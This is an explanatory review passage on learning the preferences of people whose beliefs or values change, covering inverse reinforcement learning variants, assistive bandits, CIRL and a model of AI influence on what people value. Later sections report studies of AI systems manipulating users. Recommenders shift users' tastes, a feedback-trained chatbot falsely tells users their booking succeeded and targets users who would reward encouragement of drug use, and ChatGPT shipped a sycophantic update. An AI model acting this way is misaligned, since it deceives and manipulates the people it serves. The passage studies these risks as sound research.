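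The first is that the viewer is a no-regret learner, meaning that their average regret per choice shrinks towards zero as they make more choices. Regret is the total reward they would have had from always choosing the best option, minus what they actually got. Suppose a thriller is worth 1, a comedy 0.5 and a documentary 0, and the viewer watches a comedy, then a documentary, then only thrillers. Their regret is 0.5 for the comedy plus 1 for the documentary, and it stays at 1.5 from then on. The average is 0.15 per film after ten films and 0.015 after a hundred.

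The predictor can find such a viewer's favourite by always guessing whatever they watched last. Suppose it first guesses a documentary, before it has any choice to copy. Its next guesses are a comedy, a documentary and then thrillers, one film behind the viewer. Acting on these guesses would give a regret of 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, which is the viewer's own regret plus 1 for the first guess. The paper proves that, with rewards between 0 and 1, this method's regret is never more than 1 above the limit on the viewer's regret. If the best action depends on the situation, the predictor copies the last action taken in the same situation, and the extra regret is at most 1 per situation.

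This guarantee is modest, because a predictor that copies the viewer can't do much better than the viewer. The paper also proves that no method can learn much more under this assumption. Someone who watches only thrillers from the first night has no regret, whether they dislike every other genre or like all genres equally. Their choices are the same in both cases, so however long a predictor watches, its estimate of the rewards will be badly wrong in at least one of them, which would matter once the service ran out of thrillers.

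The second assumption is that the viewer follows the Boltzmann model with a fixed β, using their own estimates of the rewards. It also assumes that these estimates approach the true rewards over time. Under the Boltzmann model, people never completely stop choosing any option, so the predictor keeps getting evidence about all of them. It counts how often the viewer has chosen each option and uses the formula to estimate the rewards from those counts.

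Suppose there are two genres, thrillers are better by one unit and β is 1. For the first 20 evenings the viewer thinks the two are equally good and picks each half the time. After that they know the true difference and pick thrillers 73 per cent of the time. If their choices match these averages, the predictor's estimate of the difference is 0 after 20 evenings, 0.78 after 100 and 0.98 after 1,000.

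Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on the predictor's total error. One part of the limit accounts for chance variation in the counts, and the other for the viewer's misjudgements. If the viewer's total misjudgement grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the predictor's average error shrinks towards zero as the number of choices grows. The limit applies only once the viewer has tried every option, and it is much looser if the viewer chooses some options very rarely.

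The predictor makes the same calculation as a static learner. It works here because the viewer eventually gets things right, so their early errors make up a shrinking share of the record. It would not work in the kitchen, where the robot's arm distorts the person's choices for as long as it is in the way.

The paper contains no experiments, and it only conjectures that a predictor could also match the Boltzmann viewer's choice probabilities at a particular rate. The second assumption requires people to estimate their rewards perfectly, which the paper acknowledges real people may never do.

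### Are a beginner's mistakes useful?

The viewer who watched only thrillers revealed little because they made no mistakes. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had already shown a general trade-off in which the less someone explores, the less accurately an observer can estimate the rewards. They developed estimators for learners that follow an "upper-confidence" rule, giving each option the benefit of the doubt until there is enough evidence against it. The worse an option is, the less often such a learner returns to it, so an observer can estimate how much worse it is from the number of returns.

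*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) instead tries to recover how much better the learner currently thinks one option is than another, while they are still exploring. It argues that an observer who never sees the rewards can't identify the truly best option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' predictor can identify it only on the assumption that the viewer will find it.

An observer can also learn from how someone improves. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) describes Bob, who watches Alice learn a board game from her grandfather. Bob doesn't speak their language, so he has to work out the aim of the game from how Alice's play changes.

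Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice can either take a piece worth 2 points or set up a position where the right next move wins 3 points and the wrong one wins nothing. She still picks that next move at random, so setting up the position is worth 1.5 points to her on average. With β = 1, she takes the piece 62 per cent of the time. From that rate, an observer who knows what the piece is worth but assumes Alice will play the next move well infers that the right move wins only 1.5 points. Bob has seen her earlier games and knows she gets the next move right half the time, so he correctly infers that it wins 3.

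Jacq and colleagues assume that at each stage the learner works out the value of every action under their current policy, then forms a new policy by applying a Boltzmann rule to those values. They prove that, under this assumption, two successive policies are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policy as the true one. In a small grid, the learner scored 0.72 after one improvement. An observer with exact knowledge of both policies recovered a reward function that led to a score of 5.68, the highest possible.

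The observer did worse when it saw only 1,000 moves from each stage. It still beat three of the four kinds of learner, but scored 3.65 against 3.99 for the fourth, which used a standard method called Q-learning. The researchers also tested four simulated robots, with scores scaled so that 0 was the learner's first observed performance and 1 its last. The observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three of them. On the fourth, a hopping robot, it scored −0.99, far worse than the learner at the start. The researchers suggest that the observer mistook the robot's frequent early falls for something rewarding.

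All of these learners were programs. People have bad days and pick up bad habits, and an observer that treats every change as an improvement would infer that they wanted the results. Later versions also make strong assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) assumes that learners adjust their behaviour in the direction that increases reward fastest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs no data beyond a record of what the learner did, but assumes that the observer knows how fast the learner learns.

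### Helping someone find out what they like

The observers so far only watch. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, consider a robot that also acts. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses between options whose rewards they don't know. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an option, such as a way of arranging their desk.
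2. The robot carries out that option or a different one.
3. The person finds out how much they like the result. The robot isn't told, and can only watch what they suggest next.

A robot that assumes the person already knows what they like might do whatever they suggest most often. Suppose a new arrangement would suit the person better, but they have a bad day the first time they try it and go back to the old one. They may never suggest the new arrangement again, and then the robot never tries it either. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can get stuck like this permanently. A better robot retries every arrangement at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise does what the person suggests most. It eventually finds the best arrangement, provided the person most often suggests the one that has worked best so far.

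The researchers then simulated people choosing between four options for 50 rounds. Each option gave a reward of 1 or 0 with a fixed but unknown probability. The table shows how much a trained robot changed the total reward.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes they know what they like |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the best record, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
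| Repeats an option after a reward, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options it is unsure about, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, a robot that ignored the person's learning was worse than no help. The, easiest person to help was one who switched options after every failure, although this is a poor strategy for someone acting alone. This person's next suggestion always shows whether the last option gave a reward, so the robot has the same information as if it received the rewards itself. A person who chooses more sensibly may reveal less about which options gave rewards.

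A robot with the wrong model of how a person learns can also do harm. A robot trained to help the person in the second row reduced the reward of the person in the first row by 0.60. But one trained for the person in the first row helped the people in all of the first four rows. Nobody knows which row is closest to real people, and Chan and colleagues call their use of simple simulated strategies a significant limitation.

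### What if the person misunderstands the machine?

People also have to learn how a device works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, separate what someone wants from what they believe about a device by first watching them do tasks with known goals. Their program looks for the laws of motion under which the person's actions would have been nearly the best available. It treats those laws as the person's beliefs about the device and uses them to interpret what the person does when the goal is unknown. It needs several training tasks, because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal could explain the person's actions in a single task.

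In the human test, 12 people played a game about landing a spacecraft. Their actions made most sense if they believed the game ran more slowly than it did. The program worked out where each action would have taken the craft under that belief, and steered it there. Each person played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without. Successful landings were significantly more common with help, and crashes were significantly less common.

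The test shows that the inferred beliefs helped with steering, but the program did not have to infer what people valued. The evidence on values comes from simulated people with scrambled controls, who might press "left" and go down. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards for them, but a version that used the inferred beliefs recovered accurate ones.

Reddy and colleagues assume that people's beliefs about the device don't change, which they consider reasonable for someone who has practised but still finds it hard to control. Yet they varied the order of the two conditions because they expected people to improve during the experiment. If a player learned the game's true speed, a program that kept correcting for the old belief would steer the craft to the wrong place.

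In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) model a person whose beliefs change. They represent the person's current understanding as a set of numbers and train a neural network to predict how those numbers change after each observation. The numbers can't be observed directly, so they train the network to find the updates that make the person's recorded actions most likely. The air-hockey robot also learned a rule for how its partner changed, but the hidden strategy in that model had no stated meaning, while here the researchers choose what the numbers represent.

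The network was trained on data from 12 people who were learning to steer a robot arm by pointing at a webcam. The arm's software made it drift to one side. Ten other people then steered the arm both with and without a robot that tried to teach them about the drift, which went in a different direction each time. The teaching robot exaggerated the drift at first so people would notice it sooner. With teaching, people's commands were significantly closer to the best ones (p = 0.001), but people did not report feeling that they had improved more. They had only three attempts of about a minute in each condition, so the study can't show whether the learning lasted.

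The numbers can also stand for a goal or a preference. In one simulation, a person wants to put an object in a tray that is too full. The robot has this information and pushes towards the empty tray until the person changes their mind. Tian and colleagues describe this as a change in the person's reward, but note that it could equally be a fixed reward with changing subgoals. Training the network can't show which description is right, because the researchers choose one beforehand. Tian and colleagues also warn that if people have a bias the model leaves out, such as short-sightedness, the network will adjust the numbers to compensate.

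### What if the person knows exactly what they want?

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) assume that the person knows the reward function from the start, the opposite of the assumption in the assistive bandit. The reward function never changes, and the robot has to infer it. The person and the robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward, so the person gains by making their actions informative.

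In the paper's example, the person first makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. If they think only about their own turn, they make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour infers that they prefer staples, but not how slight the preference is, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

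Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach the robot rather than just do the task well. In simulations of a robot learning to move around a grid, demonstrations designed to teach led to better results than demonstrations that only collected the most reward.

The theory's best pair of policies assumes not only that the person is willing to teach, but also that the person and the robot have agreed in advance how the person will act for each possible reward function and how the robot will interpret those actions. According to the paper, such perfect coordination is infeasible in reality. Milli and Dragan found that a robot that expects teaching can misread someone who is just doing the task. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made larger versions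 of the game solvable and dropped the requirement that the person be rational. But its method relies on the person knowing everything relevant, including their own reward function, so it would not suit the viewer who has yet to discover thrillers.

### Which parts of the person may change?

| Work | What may change | What must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | The person's estimates of what they like | The true rewards, and β in the Boltzmann version |
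| Jacq and colleagues | Skill | The rewards and the rule for improving |
| Chan and colleagues | What the person knows about their own tastes | The rewards and the way the person learns |
| Reddy and colleagues | Nothing, though beliefs may be wrong | Beliefs about the device, and the rewards within each task |
| Tian and colleagues | One part chosen in advance, such as beliefs or goals | Everything else, and the rule for updating that part |
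| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | How the person acts towards the robot | The rewards, and the person's knowledge of them |

Only Tian and colleagues allow the reward function itself to change, and only if the researchers choose it beforehand as the part that changes. The other methods must attribute a real change of values to something else. Suppose a viewer truly prefers comedies for 100 evenings, then prefers thrillers just as strongly for the next 100. The method that counts choices would infer that they like both equally. An observer that looks for improvement may conclude that they wanted thrillers all along but were bad at finding them, and so wrongly treat the comedies they chose as mistakes.

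Allowing both beliefs and values to change would not solve this by itself, because either change could then explain the same choices, as in the kitchen example. Reddy and colleagues avoid the problem by using tasks where they already know what the person wants. A film service has no such tasks, but it could ask new viewers how sure they are that they dislike a genre and whether they have ever tried it.

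The predictor that copies the viewer's last choice handles a change of values better than the more ambitious methods. If the viewer quickly finds their new favourite, each change adds at most one bad guess, because the predictor is only one film behind. This method doesn't need to distinguish learning from a change of values, but it also can't suggest a kind of film the viewer hasn't tried.

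## What should a system optimise if it may change what people value?

A film service that copies a viewer's last choice can keep up with changes in their taste, but it is less clear that it should when it may have caused those changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must either drop a rule she made for this situation or overrule what she wants now. Worse, an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. She could end up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

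In the bar game, machines steered people whose goals stayed fixed, so we could still use those goals to work out who was better off. Alice's goals have themselves changed, so we no longer have a fixed standard for judging whether she is better off.

### A model in which the person changes

Researchers usually describe a series of decisions as a Markov decision process, which has states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), which has five parts:

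- s, the state of the world
- θ, the person's cognitive state, meaning anything in the person that affects how they judge what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a, the AI's action
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability of each next state of the world and of the person
- R_θ, a separate reward function for each cognitive state

An AI's actions can change a person as well as the world, and the same action can get a different score depending on which of the person's cognitive states we use to judge it.

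In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The table shows how Bob scores each action.

| Action | Original Bob | Influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

Original Bob wants the system never to show him such content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants it always to do so. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's situation is ambiguous in this sense even if the system knows his scores perfectly.

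### Then or now?

One option, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, is to score each step by the person's cognitive state at that step. A recommender that tries to maximise total clicks over a long period does much the same thing, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at every one of H steps. Original Bob scores the first step at −100, and influenced Bob scores the other H − 1 steps at +100 each, for a total of 100(H − 2). Doing nothing earns 10H. Constant influence therefore earns less than doing nothing over two steps (0 against 20), but more over three (100 against 30) and ten (800 against 100). Once H is more than 2, the highest-scoring policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way.

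Concluding from these numbers that Bob is better off assumes that scores from different cognitive states are on the same scale and can be added up. If original Bob could give the first step −10,000 to protect himself, influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response, and so on without end. Optimising real-time reward can even override a preference that never changes. Suppose doing nothing is worth 5 to the original person and 25 to the influenced one, while influence is worth 0 and 20. The person would rather be left alone in both states. But over ten steps, leaving them alone earns 50, while influencing them nine times and then stopping earns 185, because the influenced person gives everything higher scores.

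The other obvious option is to score every step by the reward function the person starts with. A static learner does this by default. This protects original Bob, because influencing him for ten steps would score −1,000. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward function, the best policy is to keep him one. If he recovered, the system would push him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the system from time to time may not help, because Bob would still say he wants more of the same.

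Scoring outcomes by what people value at the start can also lead a system to move them away from those values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. If an AI assistant motivates him to become one, he will hate it. His initial values still favour encouraging him forever, even if he becomes miserable.

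### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare these two options with six others. In the table, "natural" refers to how the person would have changed if the system had done nothing.

| Notion | How it judges the system | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's state at that step | Permits unwanted influence, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Every step by the state the person ends up in | Permits even more, because earlier objections don't count |
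| Initial reward | Every step by the starting state | Permits lock-in, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the state the person would naturally have been in | Leaves original Bob alone but still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | Like real-time reward, but the person must change exactly as they naturally would | Forbids too much, often everything except doing nothing |
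| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by the current state | Permits influence that pays off at once, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one state that the designer considers correct | Permits unwanted influence if the designer chooses badly, and sometimes even if not |
| ParetoUD | Compares each policy with doing nothing, from the viewpoint of every possible state | Forbids too much when those states disagree |

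Final reward is similar to the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, because people judge an answer after reading it. If the answer flattered or misled them, their rating reflects that. In Bob's case, the best policy under final reward is to influence him, even when there is only one step.

The researchers' own proposal, ParetoUD, permits a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among those policies, it picks one that no other policy can beat for one cognitive state without being worse for another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies, because original Bob objects to any influence.

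Privileged reward would work if we knew which cognitive state was the right one. But designers would have to decide that for every kind of influence a system might have, including influence on people's hobbies and politics. The notions that compare the system with doing nothing are hard to apply to a news feed, because it has to show something and it isn't obvious what doing nothing would mean.

### Does a shorter horizon help?

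A system's horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up reward. A short horizon prevents influence that takes many steps to carry out. It can also leave too few steps for influence to make up for the reward lost at first, as when Bob's system looks only two steps ahead.

However, some influence brings an immediate reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a news article is worth 2 to a reader who trusts a service and 1 to a reader who doesn't. A clickbait headline is worth 3, but destroys that trust. A system that optimises only for the next step picks the clickbait. Over four steps, clickbait followed by three articles totals 6, while four articles total 8, so a system with a longer horizon would choose the articles. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube began exploring longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. But a longer horizon could also make it worthwhile to get people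 addicted, which takes time.

Designers may not know how far ahead their system is optimising. Suppose a service always picks the video that it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. It chooses one video at a time, but each prediction covers the rest of the session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the service keeps retraining on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session.

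### Have the person's values changed at all?

A DR-MDP doesn't separate adapted behaviour from changed values. Its θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and Carroll and colleagues call it a "cognitive state" because reward learners mix these together. They informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available reward learner infers about them at the time. They think a change of belief should generally not count as a change of reward, but they rely on the learner to distinguish the two.

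A learner that can't tell a change in effort from a change in preference will wrongly record changes in a person's reward. In the kitchen, a person might take the right-hand cup to avoid reaching past the robot's arm, and a static learner would record this as a switch to preferring that cup. Under real-time reward, the robot should then keep offering the right-hand cup.

Before the robot arrived, the person took the left cup 73 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 0.73. With the arm in the way, they take it 27 per cent of the time, and the extra effort lowers its reward from 1 to −1, so their average reward is −0.27. They lose an average of one unit of reward every morning. The robot would not detect the loss, because by its updated estimate the person still gets their favourite cup 73 per cent of the time. If a machine updates its estimate of people's values when only the effort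 has changed, it can make an option harder to choose and then treat people's avoidance of it as a preference.

Keeping an old estimate of someone's values when only their tactics have changed causes a different problem. If the music service does this with the listener who skips a children's song they enjoy, it correctly assumes that they like the song but ignores the skips, which were their way of asking for variety. A service that penalised itself for every apparent change in preferences could do more harm. It would count the skips as a change it had caused, and might avoid giving people controls that they could use in this way.

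Neither freezing the objective nor updating it is safe as a general rule, so designers need to test whether people have adapted to the system or changed their values before choosing what it should optimise.

### Do trained systems influence people?

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) had earlier trained recommenders on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The users' tastes drifted to suit the content they expected to see. Users with some tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to satisfy, so a recommender could satisfy users more by moving them towards those tastes.

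A recommender that planned many steps ahead drove users' preferences into one small region, and one that planned only one step ahead did so to a lesser degree. The table shows the average total reward when the researchers scored the same choices by three sets of preferences. They used random recommendations to approximate how people would change without a recommender.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
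|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, penalised for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender scored highest by users' current preferences but slightly below zero by their original ones. The researchers trained the penalised version on all three scores, so its high scores in the last two columns are no surprise. It is more useful to know that this version lost about 30 per cent of the reward measured by current preferences.

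A company would have to estimate such shifts before deployment, without seeing anyone's true preferences. The researchers tried this with a user model trained only on past recommendations and choices. It ranked the penalised and unpenalised recommenders correctly but greatly overestimated the combined score of one unpenalised recommender, at 7.17 instead of the true 3.36.

The researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they say that real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways. The simulation shows that a recommender can learn to manipulate users without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show how often real services reward manipulation.

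Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found similar behaviour in chatbots. They took a safety-trained language model and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The chatbot learned to tell users that a failed flight booking had succeeded, and to encourage drug use in people who wanted approval for it. In one experiment, where only 2 per cent of users would reward such encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background details and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

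Two remedies worked only partly. Adding safety data to the training mix made little difference, even when it was three quarters of the total. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often detected no problem.

These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so a short horizon did not prevent the problem. Training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer horizons make it worse. Most of what the chatbots learned also did not change users' values. Someone who wrongly thinks they have a flight still wants what they wanted before, and would take back the thumbs-up if they knew the truth. Carroll and colleagues mention the option of scoring each answer by what the user would think of it if their beliefs were correct.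 This would remove the incentive to lie about the flight, but someone would have to establish what the correct beliefs were.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly to earn "Love" reactions, a heart that users can attach to a message. They randomly assigned real users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. Love reactions rose by 9.7 per cent when the training gave them a light weight and by 28 per cent when it gave them a heavier one, compared with the version without this training. The chatbot's tone became more "positive and bubbly", and too much of this training produced sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Its scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat.

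Random assignment shows that the training caused the extra hearts, but not whether anyone came to want a bubblier chatbot. Users tend to add hearts when ending a conversation warmly, so a chatbot that says goodbye affectionately could get more hearts from people whose tastes haven't changed.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and that this probably contributed. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company went ahead because the users who tried it seemed to like it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback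 and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait, but if they come to depend on it, a measure of long-term satisfaction would reward it.

More recent work treats influence on preferences as a central problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through interacting with a system, so a high rate of satisfied requests can't show whether the system respects their agency or has shaped what they ask for. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants still aim at the preferences they currently infer. These arguments concern what systems should aim for, not how much today's assistants change people's values.

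### When is influence welcome?

A ban on influence would rule out some of the most useful things an AI system could do. People use a tutor or a therapy chatbot because they hope to think differently afterwards, and a good music teacher changes a pupil's tastes.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged now, but once she has some energy she will approve of it, even for times when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, yet many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other system should leave Bob alone. No formula that uses only the scores and the probabilities of change can give both answers, so the difference has to come from something the model leaves out, such as whether the person can still think clearly or would approve of how the change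 came about.

ParetoUD allows some influence. For example, if Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, but would be glad of either career once in it, an AI system may encourage Taylor towards one of them, because staying stuck is the worst outcome from every point of view. The system may also teach maths to a pupil who rates each lesson at 1 now and would rate it at 5 after coming to enjoy the subject, provided the pupil would rate having no lesson at 0 both now and then. If the pupil rates lessons at −1 now, ParetoUD forbids them, however grateful the pupil would be later. Real-time reward would allow those lessons, but it would also allow what happened to Bob.

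A person's opinion of the change itself could help separate such cases. Diana might say, even while tired, that she wishes she enjoyed exercise, whereas Bob originally had no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. A DR-MDP can't represent this directly, because its reward functions score the AI's actions and what happens in the world, but not the change from one set of preferences to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding scores for these changes. A system would still have to learn those scores from what people say and do, and Alice's two instructions show that people can also change their minds about whether they want a change.
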